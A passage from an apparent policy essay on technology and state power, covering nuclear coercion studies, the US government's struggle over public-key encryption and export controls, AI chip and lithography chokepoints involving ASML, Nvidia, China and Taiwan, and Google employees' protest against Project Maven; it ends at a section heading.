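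Both results can be true because they answer different questions. Sechser and Fuhrmann ask whether having the bomb makes a demand more likely to succeed, mostly against countries without one. Kroenig asks whether a larger arsenal helps in a crisis between two countries that both have the bomb, and he counts successful defence as well as successful demands. His sample is small, and the observations are not independent, since one side's victory usually means the other's defeat and several pairs of countries come from the same crisis. The stronger nuclear power was also often stronger in other ways, or cared more about the outcome. Sechser and Fuhrmann's list of explicit threats, in turn, omits any government that gave way before anyone threatened it.

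Only Sechser and Fuhrmann's data apply to the years from 1945 to 1949, because Kroenig's require at least two nuclear powers and the United States was then the only one. Their evidence suggests that the monopoly gave the United States little power to force other countries to act. It may still have deterred a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, but nobody knows how likely Stalin was to attack without it.

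## Public-key cryptography and the US government, 1976–2000

Methods of encryption, which scramble a message so that only the intended reader can understand it, are much easier to acquire than nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union still had to pay for reactors and uranium mines after stealing the design of the atomic bomb, but anyone who has read how an encryption method works can write a program for it, and anyone who has the program can copy it for almost nothing. Before the 1970s, encryption research in the United States belonged almost entirely to the government, above all to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. University researchers then began to publish their own methods.

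In older systems the sender and receiver share one secret key, so they have to meet or trust a courier before they can exchange encrypted messages. Public-key cryptography uses two keys, one to lock a message and another to open it. A bank can publish the first and keep the second secret, so a customer who has never dealt with the bank can write to it securely. The system's strength comes from what *Non-secret encryption* calls a trapdoor function, a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to undo without an extra piece of information.

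A small example uses the prime numbers 3 and 11, whose product is 33. The bank publishes 33 and the number 3. To send the message 4, the customer raises it to the power of 3, which gives 64, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 31. The bank, whose private key is 7, raises 31 to the power of 7, keeps the remainder after dividing by 33, and gets 4 again. Anyone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can calculate (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20 and then find the private key, because multiplying 7 by the published 3 gives 21, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. Real keys use primes hundreds of digits long, and nobody has published a practical way to recover such primes from their product with an ordinary computer.

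Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of two keys in 1976. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) soon followed with the version in the example, known as RSA after their initials. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* describes Diffie and Hellman's ideas as the foundation of most security protocols in regular use on the internet. The NSA, which is part of that department, was much less pleased with the ideas when they were published.

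### The secret British discovery

Employees of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, had found the same methods first. James Ellis wrote two papers in 1970 on what he called "non-secret encryption". Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, traces Ellis's inspiration to a wartime idea from Bell Telephone's laboratories, in which the receiver of a call adds noise to the line. The noise drowns out the call for an eavesdropper, but the receiver knows what he added and can subtract it. Ellis's colleague Clifford Cocks discovered what is essentially RSA in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson discovered a method equivalent to Diffie and Hellman's. GCHQ disclosed all this in December 1997, shortly after Ellis died.

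It is hard to see what the British state gained from keeping the discovery secret. The three men belonged to a group whose main job, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*, was to provide secure codes for the government and armed forces. Public-key cryptography is most useful to strangers on an open network, whereas an army can send keys to its own units by courier. Secrecy kept Ellis's idea from everyone else for about six years, and for the next 21 it mostly hid that Britain had been first. LinuxSecurity's *GCHQ's Role In Advancing Public Key Cryptography For Online Security* suggests that GCHQ wanted to conceal how closely it worked with the NSA, but this is a second-hand account. Some of the benefits may still be classified.

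GCHQ's head start in public-key encryption was of little use to it in the 1990s. Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret* reports that before the 1997 general election, GCHQ pressed the British government to outlaw public-key encryption unless the agency held everyone's private keys. GCHQ's own staff had invented the technique, but by then any student could look it up in a library.

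### The NSA and the researchers

Jade Leung's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (2019), describes how the NSA first tried to stop the new research through its main public funder, the National Science Foundation. In 1977 the NSA told Fred Weingarten, who ran computer research at the foundation, that federal law gave it exclusive control over cryptography research. When Weingarten challenged this, the NSA backed down and offered to review grant proposals instead. The foundation agreed, but pointed out that a review would miss many of the most troublesome findings, because they tended to come by accident from theoretical computer science.

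That July an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that it would break federal rules if it let researchers present papers on encryption at a conference in October. Several universities backed their professors, and the conference went ahead. In 1978 the NSA used the Invention Secrecy Act, which lets agencies classify patent applications, to obtain secrecy orders against two inventors outside the government. One of them, George Davida of the University of Wisconsin, made his order public. His chancellor denounced the NSA, which then lifted the order. The NSA lifted the other order, against the freelance researcher Carl Nicolai, after an outcry in the press.

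The NSA had more success when it asked researchers to cooperate. A panel of the American Council on Education rejected compulsory limits on research but proposed that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. Many did, and the NSA reportedly suggested changes to fewer than one paper in ten. It did ask Xerox to suppress a paper by its employee Ralph Merkle that described faster algorithms. Xerox agreed, but a reviewer who objected put the paper on the internet, and the NSA withdrew its request.

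Szilard and his colleagues had kept their results out of the journals in 1940 because they feared that Germany would use them. Most academic cryptographers of the 1970s shared no such enemy with the NSA, and some thought people needed protection from government surveillance. The NSA therefore had to rely on law and persuasion, and the law was weaker than the agency had claimed. President Reagan extended the NSA's formal authority in the 1980s, but by then it had turned most of its attention to companies.

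### Standards and the Clipper chip

The government had more control over the encryption it bought for itself. In the mid-1970s it adopted an algorithm from IBM as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, for its unclassified information and for private firms. At the NSA's insistence, IBM cut the key by more than half, to 56 bits. This left 2⁵⁶ possible keys, about 72 million billion, few enough for an attacker to try them all. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a DES key this way with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

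Many people suspected that the NSA had wanted a code that it could break. But once firms had adopted DES, the NSA could not easily get them to give it up. In the late 1980s it tried to replace DES with secret algorithms in sealed chips, but banks had spent heavily on DES, and the National Bureau of Standards recertified it in 1988 over the NSA's objections. The NSA did get its way on a standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. The Bureau's successor wanted to use RSA, but under pressure from the NSA and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) it adopted an NSA design in 1994, despite more than a hundred mostly critical comments from industry and the public.

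In April 1993 President Bill Clinton approved a more ambitious scheme, the Clipper chip. Manufacturers would build the chip into telephones, where it would encrypt calls with an algorithm called Skipjack. The government would hold copies of the keys "in escrow", so that police with a court order could listen. The scheme was voluntary, but the State Department promised to relax export controls on products with the chip, and Skipjack was much stronger than anything firms could otherwise sell abroad.

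The announcement drew 320 official comments, all but two of them negative, and even the Department of Energy opposed the standard. Companies doubted that any foreign customer would buy a telephone that American agencies could tap. Civil liberties groups feared that the chip would become compulsory, and FBI files released in 1995 confirmed that the bureau had hoped it would. Researchers at AT&T, which was to sell the first devices, found an easy way around the escrow mechanism, so a criminal could have used Skipjack without giving the police a usable key.

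The Justice Department agreed to buy 9,000 of the devices to start the market. Everyone else bought fewer than 8,000, and by late 1995 the scheme had failed. The administration tried again in 1996 with a version in which private "trusted third parties" would keep the keys, but leading cryptographers published a detailed critique and few companies took part. A voluntary scheme could work only if customers could not easily get strong encryption elsewhere, and by the mid-1990s they could download it for free.

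### Encryption as a weapon

Export control was the government's strongest tool. The State Department's Munitions List included encryption "alongside bombs and flamethrowers", in the Electronic Frontier Foundation's words, quoted in *Bernstein v. United States*. Americans could use strong encryption at home, but a company needed a licence to sell it abroad and seldom got one. Many firms did not want to make two versions of a product, so they also sold the weak, exportable version to Americans. The FBI acknowledged that export controls might have slowed the spread of encryption within the United States.

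Export controls did much less to stop foreigners from making their own encryption products. In the early 1990s an American trade association counted 288 encryption products made in the United States and 210 made elsewhere. Some American companies supplied strong encryption through foreign subsidiaries. Steve Walker, a former NSA official, told Congress in 1993 that the government was succeeding only in crippling the exports of a vital American industry. Representative Maria Cantwell prepared a bill to relax the rules, but dropped it two days before the vote, after Vice President Al Gore wrote to her about a new proposal for key recovery. The firms had persuaded many legislators by then, but the administration could still delay changes to the rules.

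In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a freelance programmer who feared that the government was about to tighten its control over encryption, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that encrypts email with public keys. Volunteers as far apart as Amsterdam and Auckland helped improve it. In 1993 the government opened a criminal investigation into whether he had broken the export rules, and it closed the case in 1996 without bringing charges. The investigation must have frightened Zimmermann, and perhaps others who were considering similar releases, but even with a conviction the government could not have recalled the copies already distributed. A developer who releases an AI model's weights similarly gives up control over the copies.

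Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it along with a paper. The State Department classed the program as a "defense article" that needed an export licence, and Bernstein went to court. According to FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999), courts almost never review such decisions unless the exporter can claim that the government has violated a constitutional right. Bernstein argued that source code, the form in which people write and read programs, is speech, and that the government could not require a licence to publish it.

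A federal district court agreed with Bernstein. In late 1996 the government moved most encryption from the State Department's rules to the Commerce Department's, so he challenged the new rules and won again. On 6 May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld his victory two to one because the rules worked as a "prepublication licensing scheme". According to Internet Library, one judge in the majority saw merit in the dissenter's view that source code is often not expressive, and suggested that the Supreme Court might review the case.

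The government asked for a rehearing before a larger panel, and the court agreed and withdrew its ruling. Before the rehearing, the government loosened its rules again, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back to the lower court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Bernstein amended his complaint because he thought the new rules were still too burdensome. He had shown the government that it might lose, but his case left no binding appeals decision to protect other programmers.

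The administration had begun to relax the controls in September 1998, when Gore announced that American firms could export encryption to their foreign subsidiaries. In January 2000 it gave firms much greater freedom to export, especially products for retail customers. It is difficult to tell how much of this Bernstein caused. Software companies complained of lost sales worth hundreds of millions of dollars, members of Congress repeatedly introduced bills to end the controls, and a National Research Council committee had concluded that the controls weakened American security products. The controls were also becoming less effective every year.

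### Who got their way

Diffie, Hellman and their successors could not have bargained with the government over what they knew, because they had already published it. This did them little harm, since they wanted other people to have strong encryption. If know-how is easy to copy, someone who wants it to spread can succeed by publishing it, while an agency that wants to contain it has to stop every copy. GCHQ and the NSA had therefore chosen a harder task than the few academics had, despite having far more money and legal authority.

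The main beneficiaries were the people who could now shop, bank and write to each other privately, and the companies that sold them the means to do so. Some inventors profited too, and the inventors of RSA founded their own company. But in the disputes of the 1990s, the researchers mostly supported an industry that could talk to Congress about jobs and exports. Nearly 50,000 people, chiefly cryptographers and security professionals, signed a petition against Clipper, but it might have achieved much less if foreign customers had been happy to buy the chips. The opponents also benefited from a divided government, as the atomic scientists had in 1945 and 1946, because Congress was much more open to their arguments than the security agencies.

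Although the agencies lost, they had delayed the spread of strong encryption for years, and they went on to find ways around it. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents about Bullrun, the NSA's secret programme to defeat the encryption of online communications. The NSA broke into computer networks, worked with willing companies and weakened products. It also tapped the links between data centres at Google and Yahoo. When Yahoo resisted handing over customers' data under another programme, Prism, the government reportedly threatened it with a fine of $250,000 a day.

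The NSA also promoted a flawed standard for generating the random numbers that encryption programs use to make keys. Two Microsoft researchers showed in 2007 that the generator might contain a back door. Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid the company RSA Security $10 million to make it the default in its products. None of these methods required the NSA to solve the mathematical problem behind the RSA algorithm. The algorithm was already public, but the NSA had jurisdiction over many of the companies that built it into products or carried the messages.

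Snowden's leaks gave companies a commercial reason to resist, because foreign customers no longer trusted them. Apple and Google began to encrypt their phones by default. In February 2016 a court ordered Apple to help the FBI open the phone of a man who had taken part in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. Apple refused, and the next month the FBI dropped its demand because it had obtained the phone's data without Apple's help.

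### Leung's model and her forecasts for AI

Leung studied cryptography to find out who was likely to govern AI. She looked for technologies with great economic value, importance for national security and many uses, which she calls strategic general purpose technologies. Her other two cases are aerospace and biotechnology, also in the United States. She left out nuclear technology because its uses are too narrow.

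In her model of a technology's life, researchers first make the basic discoveries, often with public money. Firms then turn these discoveries into products and take over most of the funding and innovation. Finally, as security worries grow, the state tries to regain control through legislation.

| Actor | Main goals | What grows as the technology matures | What shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | economic growth, military strength, lower security risks | use of legislation; dependence on commercial technology | share of research funding; ability to innovate |
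| Firms | profit | research funding; ability to innovate; legal constraints | freedom to sell abroad |
| Researchers | pursuing research | dependence on firms | ability to innovate; political influence |

The broad pattern fits cryptography well, but some of Leung's findings depart from the model. Aerospace companies had less power than she expected because they could not survive without government contracts, whereas companies in the other two industries had plenty of private customers. She had also expected the public to turn against firms that sold technology to the state, but found clear evidence of such a backlash only in cryptography, where it was mainly directed at well-known consumer companies while less visible contractors kept working with the NSA.

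The model's fit with history is weaker evidence than it looks, because Leung refined the model while studying the cases. Three technologies from one country are also a small sample. More importantly, the model is better at predicting whether a state will try to regain control than whether it will succeed. The US government tightened export rules for satellite makers but relaxed them for encryption companies.

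In 2019 Leung made three deliberately conservative forecasts for AI. She expected the US government to constrain AI firms more through legislation and to use export controls to keep technology, knowledge and talent from rivals, especially China. Given the experience with encryption, she thought such controls would have limited effect on software and would meet strong opposition from firms and researchers.

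Leung also expected AI firms to split into those that refused to work with the state on defence and those that sold to it willingly, and she expected contractors out of the public eye to fill any gap. She predicted that AI researchers would lose political influence as firms took over more of the innovation and the state restricted visas and publication. Her prediction about researchers went against the mood of the time, since Google employees had just pushed the company out of a military project, but she thought such victories might prove to be anomalies.

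She acknowledged that AI could break the pattern in several ways. A company with sufficiently advanced AI might become richer and more powerful than any company before it. Rivalry with China might let the state organise the industry much more tightly than she expected. Researchers might keep their influence if their unusually international community learned to act together.

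## Advanced chip-making and the states that control it

Leung expected export controls to have limited effect on software, which is easy to copy. Advanced chips are extremely hard to copy. A company that stole every drawing of a modern chip factory would still need the machines, the suppliers and thousands of people who had run such a factory before. If know-how ever gives its holders power over states, it should do so in chip-making, because states badly want advanced chips and can hardly get them from anyone else.

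### Why so few companies can do it

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the chips that AI runs on but owns no chip factories. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the chips, using extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to print the finest patterns on them. The only established maker of these machines is ASML, a Dutch company.

A lithography machine projects a pattern onto a silicon wafer that has a light-sensitive coating. Shorter wavelengths of light can print finer lines, so more transistors fit on a chip. ASML's older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use wavelengths down to 193 nanometres, and its extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors. A laser produces the light by hitting some 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second. The mirrors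 come from the German firm Zeiss, and the light source from Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013. Thousands of other suppliers contribute parts. ASML spent about two decades on the technology before chipmakers could use it in mass production.

Much of TSMC's know-how is practical skill. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps, and an error in any of them can ruin it. Engineers raise the share of usable chips by running the factory and correcting what goes wrong. Intel and Samsung also own EUV machines but have struggled to match TSMC, so the machines alone are not enough.

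The economist Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared the steps of the AI supply chain on the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to judge how concentrated a market is. If sᵢ is the market share of supplier i, the index is

HHI = 10,000 × Σ sᵢ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of suppliers' percentage shares. A single supplier scores 10,000, four equal suppliers score 2,500, and US agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. TSMC does about 90 per cent of advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a working AI chip. Akimitsu leaves the small unnamed suppliers out of the sum, so advanced packaging scores 90² = 8,100.

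| Step | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (one firm) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 |
| Rare-earth processing | 90% (China) | 8,100 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 |
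| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |

Taiwan makes 92 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and one firm supplies about 86 per cent of AI accelerators, the processors that do most of the computation for AI. Concentration is therefore much higher among suppliers of chips and materials than among the AI companies that regulators usually focus on.

However, the table mixes companies with countries. Gallium, a metal used in some chips, scores 9,804 because Akimitsu counts all Chinese producers as one supplier, which makes sense only if the Chinese government can make them act together. Frontier model development scores about 5,500 when counted by country the same way, since the United States and China dominate it.

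A high score is also weak evidence about prices. If gallium accounted for 0.1 per cent of a chip's cost, doubling its price would raise the chip's cost by only 0.1 per cent. But a factory that needs gallium and cannot get any has to stop. Akimitsu concludes that the real danger is losing supply, and that competition authorities can do little about it because they cannot order a second firm to start making EUV machines.

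### Turning dependence into power

The economist Albert Hirschman explained in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) how a state can turn trade into political power. A government's threat to stop trading with another country is strong if that country would suffer much more from the break and could not soon find new buyers or suppliers. In 1938 Germany took more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2 per cent of Germany's trade. The Bulgarian government therefore had good reason to keep Germany content even without a threat.

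In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman noted that payments, data and goods often pass through a few hubs that private companies built for commercial reasons. A state with jurisdiction over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or shut an adversary out, which they call the chokepoint effect. For example, SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, cut off Iranian banks in 2012 after the European Union adopted sanctions and the US Congress threatened its own.

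In Hirschman's account, a large country gains power over a small one that depends on it, whereas in Farrell and Newman's account, the company that runs a hub may gain nothing and may not want the policy. ASML is a good test of the difference because it has no real competitor in EUV machines and its home state is neither the United States nor China.

### How the United States stopped ASML's sales

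In 2018 the Chinese chipmaker SMIC ordered an EUV machine, and the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to export it. American officials first looked for a way to block the sale under US law. US export rules covered a foreign product bound for China if US-made parts made up more than 25 per cent of its value, but ASML's machine fell below that threshold. The officials then tried diplomacy. When the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, visited Washington in July 2019, the White House gave him an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology. The Dutch government had let the licence lapse and did not renew it. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) describes how Chinese chipmakers turned to DUV machines instead.

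The US government also had a stronger legal tool, the foreign direct product rule. This extends US law to goods that contain no American parts if the manufacturer made them with certain American technology, software or equipment. In 2020 the government used the rule to cut off Huawei, the case Walt cites as proof of state power. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders because it could not run its factories without American equipment.

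In October 2022 the United States barred American toolmakers from supplying China's most advanced chip factories and Americans from helping them. ASML told its staff in the United States to stop serving customers in China. The American toolmakers feared that Dutch and Japanese competitors would take their sales, which gave the US government another reason to press the Dutch and Japanese governments to add controls of their own. Both governments agreed in January 2023, and from that September ASML needed a Dutch licence to export its better DUV machines.

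That October the US government also claimed control over some older DUV models bound for advanced Chinese factories, this time regardless of how small their share of American parts was. In September 2024 the Dutch government introduced its own licence requirement for those models, so ASML could again apply in The Hague instead of Washington. This returned the formal decision to the Dutch government, which used it much as the US government wanted.

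The dispute continued in 2026 over the MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress that would bar ASML from selling or servicing chip machines in China. IO+ estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. The servicing ban could hurt Chinese chipmakers even if they bought no new machines, because the ones they own need maintenance and spare parts. NL Times reports in *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) that the Dutch trade minister was irritated after talks in Washington in June. In November his government rejected the bill and called its reach over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners, according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026).

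ASML has lost less from export controls than one might expect. Its annual sales grew from €11.8 billion in 2019 to about €32.7 billion in 2025 because chipmakers outside China wanted all the EUV machines it could build. China still provided 33 per cent of its revenue in 2025, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), largely because the controls let it sell many older machines there. The MATCH Act would threaten those sales.

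The Dutch government's gains are harder to identify. It avoided an open conflict with its most important ally, but it did not turn ASML's position into any visible concession from Washington. It may have shared some of the American worries about Chinese weapons, in which case American pressure changed its decisions less than the sequence of events suggests. In principle, it could have threatened to withhold machines from American chipmakers, but the US government could have responded by cutting ASML off from the light sources made in San Diego. The Netherlands also relies on the United States for its defence. Hirschman's reasoning applies to everything two countries exchange, and when all of that is counted, the Dutch are much more dependent on the United States than the United States is on them.

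### Nvidia between two governments

Nvidia is an American company, so the US government needed no foreign partner to control its sales. The government imposed the first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022. According to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, it tightened them a year later to stop companies from selling chips designed to fall just below the limits. Nvidia then developed the H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market. In April 2025 the Trump administration halted H20 sales too, and Nvidia took a charge of $5.5 billion. Three months later the administration reversed the decision, as Becher (2025) explains in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

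Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for months to sell better chips to China, arguing that keeping American firms out would help their Chinese competitors. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 there, a much stronger chip than the H20, though not Nvidia's best. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) sets out the conditions. Shipments to China could not exceed half the number Nvidia sold for use in the United States, an independent American laboratory had to test the chips, and the government charged a 25 per cent tariff as they passed through the country.

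The next obstacle was the Chinese government. In March 2026 Huang said that Nvidia had clearance from both governments. Yet in May, Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reported that the US government had approved about ten buyers, each for up to 75,000 chips, and that Nvidia had not delivered any. The buyers had pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government, which wanted them to use domestic chips and reportedly worried that chips routed through the United States might contain hidden vulnerabilities. In August it let in a limited number of H200s. By November about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

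Chinese companies had also been renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, above all in Malaysia, which provided an estimated 24 per cent of China's AI computing power, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. In mid-November 2026 the US government closed most of this route. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H200s. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad, so a Malaysian owner may need American permission before renting out chips it bought years ago.

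This goes further than the rule the United States used against Huawei, because it regulates a service that one foreign company provides to another. The legal basis may be weak. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency in charge of export controls, had advised that its regulations did not cover such services and had asked Congress for a new law. The agency's own announcement attributed the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, a sign of disagreement within the government.

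On 17 November Nvidia disclosed that it had stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason. Jensen Huang had lost that job the week before, after reports of an affair with a woman whom the US government was investigating for possible links to Chinese intelligence. Beijing denied trying to spy on him. The board said it did not intend to reinstate him, but did so on 23 November after Trump and Vice President JD Vance intervened. Action News Jax's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* quotes Trump as saying, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do."

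Huang's lobbying probably helped to bring about the H200 decision, and the president would hardly have listened to him if Nvidia had been easy to replace. But Trump never let him sell Blackwell, the generation after the H200, and his return did not undo the November rule. Kress said that demand for Nvidia's newest chips was so strong that the rule would not affect the company's total revenue, although the investment bank Jefferies had forecast that it would lose $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue the following year. A company that can sell all its output elsewhere has less reason to fight its government over one market, and the government loses less by closing that market.

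### China's own chokepoint

China responded to American chip controls with controls on minerals. In 2023 it began to require export licences for gallium and germanium, and in December 2024 it banned their export to the United States. In 2025, during the trade war over Trump's tariffs, it restricted rare earths, a group of metals needed for strong magnets in cars, missiles and chip-making equipment. That October it copied the American method of controlling foreign goods, claiming control over some with as little as 0.1 per cent of Chinese rare earths by value.

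It worked, at least for a time. At a meeting in South Korea later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to a truce. The United States lowered some tariffs and suspended a new rule that would have extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of the listed companies. China suspended its newest controls. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) credits the minerals with helping to make Washington back down. Nuclear threats rarely compelled anyone in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, but a government can withhold magnets for a few weeks without causing a catastrophe, and the shortage affects factories almost at once.

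The November 2026 rule is evidence that this power has limits. The United States imposed it during the truce. The Chinese government threatened countermeasures, but a week later it extended its suspension of the mineral ban. A researcher at China's Commerce Ministry said that Beijing was being patient and still had "many options". Xi may be saving the threat for something he cares about more, or he may doubt that carrying it out would be worthwhile.

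China's position could also weaken each time China uses it. Akimitsu shows that the concentration comes much more from factories and skill than from geology. China has about half of the world's rare-earth reserves but does 90 per cent of the processing, and it refines 79 per cent of the world's cobalt with barely 1 per cent of the ore. Gallium is a by-product of refining alumina, the raw material for aluminium. Western refineries process about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it. Since China's first controls in 2023, companies in Australia, Canada, Greece and elsewhere have announced projects to recover it. Alternatives to China's rare earths will take longer, because processing plants are slow to build and the usual substitute magnet is about a tenth as strong.

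### Do the controls speed up substitution?

Huang's argument against the chip controls has the same form. Nvidia had about 95 per cent of China's market for advanced chips before the controls tightened. By August 2026, it was already too late for Nvidia because domestic chips had taken over, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that American officials approved the H200 partly in the hope of slowing China's drive for independence.

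But China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and in 2014 it set up a large state fund to build one. The controls gave Chinese AI companies a reason to buy domestic chips they would otherwise have avoided, but also denied Chinese chipmakers the machines to make good ones. When the United States offered the better H200, the Chinese government held most of the chips at the border to protect demand for domestic ones. This counts against Huang's argument, because more American sales would probably not have persuaded China to give up on its own industry.

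Chinese companies still need foreign compute. After the November rule, Tencent warned that it might take longer to develop a future model, and Alibaba said it could scale back its plans for data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. The controls seem to have slowed China's AI companies while strengthening the country's efforts to do without American chips. Which effect matters more depends on how soon those efforts succeed.

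Lithography is the hardest part to replace. In 2023 Huawei surprised American officials with a phone whose main chip SMIC had made on DUV machines by printing the finest layers in several passes. This method is slow and wastes more chips. In December 2025 a Reuters investigation described a prototype EUV machine that a team including former ASML engineers had built in a Shenzhen laboratory. It produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Even 2030 may be optimistic, because ASML needed many years to go from its first prototypes to mass production. However, the Chinese team knows that the method works and has people who have done it before. Soviet bomb-makers in 1945 also knew that a bomb could be built, but they had no one who had built one, though their spies' reports partly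 made up for this.

### Does the chip industry protect Taiwan?

Taiwan depends on its chip-making know-how for security as well as revenue. China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. Many Taiwanese politicians believe in a "silicon shield", a phrase the journalist Craig Addison used as a book title in 2001. On this view, China will not invade because a war would cut off chips its economy needs. The United States also needs the chips, so it has a strong reason to defend Taiwan.

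American export controls have weakened the argument as it applies to China. TSMC is no longer allowed to make the most advanced AI chips for Chinese customers, so China would lose less than before if the factories stopped, and the United States would lose more. China could hardly seize the factories in working order. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invader could not operate them because they rely on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. But a Chinese leader who mainly wanted to deny the chips to the United States would not need working factories. Chips also have little to do with why China wants Taiwan, since the Communist Party claimed it decades before TSMC existed.

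The American part of the shield has a different weakness, which is that the more the United States fears losing TSMC's chips, the more it wants them made at home. TSMC has promised to invest $165 billion in Arizona, and if its factories there succeed, Taiwan will become easier to replace. In 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, proposed that the United States should make half of the chips it needs. Taiwan's government rejected an even split and tries to keep the newest manufacturing processes on the island, but it cannot refuse every American demand because it relies on American weapons and hopes for American help in a war.

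Nobody can measure how much the shield contributes to deterrence. China has not invaded Taiwan since TSMC became indispensable, but it also did not invade in the nearly four decades between the Communist victory in 1949 and TSMC's founding in 1987.

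## AI company employees who threatened to withhold their work

The people who train frontier AI models can leave for a competitor, often within weeks. Brookings' *Researchers United*, a commentary that a venture capitalist wrote at the start of Donald Trump's second term, explains why this worries their employers. Thousands of people could do most of the jobs at an ordinary technology company, but an accomplished engineer once told the author that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art AI model. The number has grown since, but the best researchers can still earn $5 million a year or more. Companies cannot quickly train replacements, because much of the work requires the equivalent of a doctorate.

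When a researcher leaves, the company also immediately loses their practical skill, and a rival usually gains it. Some researchers who leave start rival companies, as former OpenAI employees did when they founded Anthropic. The technology also changes so fast that a newcomer's training may be out of date by the time it ends, as Steinhorn (2026) points out in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*.

Employees who object to a military contract usually want to change what a government does. To succeed, they must get their employer to refuse the contract, and the government must then be unable to buy the same thing from someone else.

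### Google and Project Maven

In September 2017 Google agreed to supply AI tools for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that analysed footage from drones. The contract was part of a push by Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, to sell to the government, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). The Intercept (2019) reported that other large technology companies had also wanted the contract.

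The contract became public in March 2018. In April, about 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Castelino's *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (2018). The Intercept (2018) reported that nearly a dozen employees resigned and more than 700 academics signed their own letter. On 1 June, Greene told her staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019.

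A week later Pichai published a set of AI principles. Google promised not to build weapons, or any other technology meant mainly to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people" (quoted in Data Center Dynamics). Google also ruled out surveillance that violated international norms. But SecurityWeek's *Google Won't Use Artificial Intelligence for Weapons* reported that Pichai said the company would continue to work with the military in many other areas.

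The employees clearly won against Google, which gave up a contract it wanted and made a public promise. They had much less effect on the Pentagon, because other companies took over the work. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, became the most prominent of them. The US military has reportedly used Maven to select targets in its war with Iran, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. Dahl would have said that the employees' power had a narrow scope, since it covered only what one supplier sold and the Pentagon had other suppliers.

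### Google returns to military work

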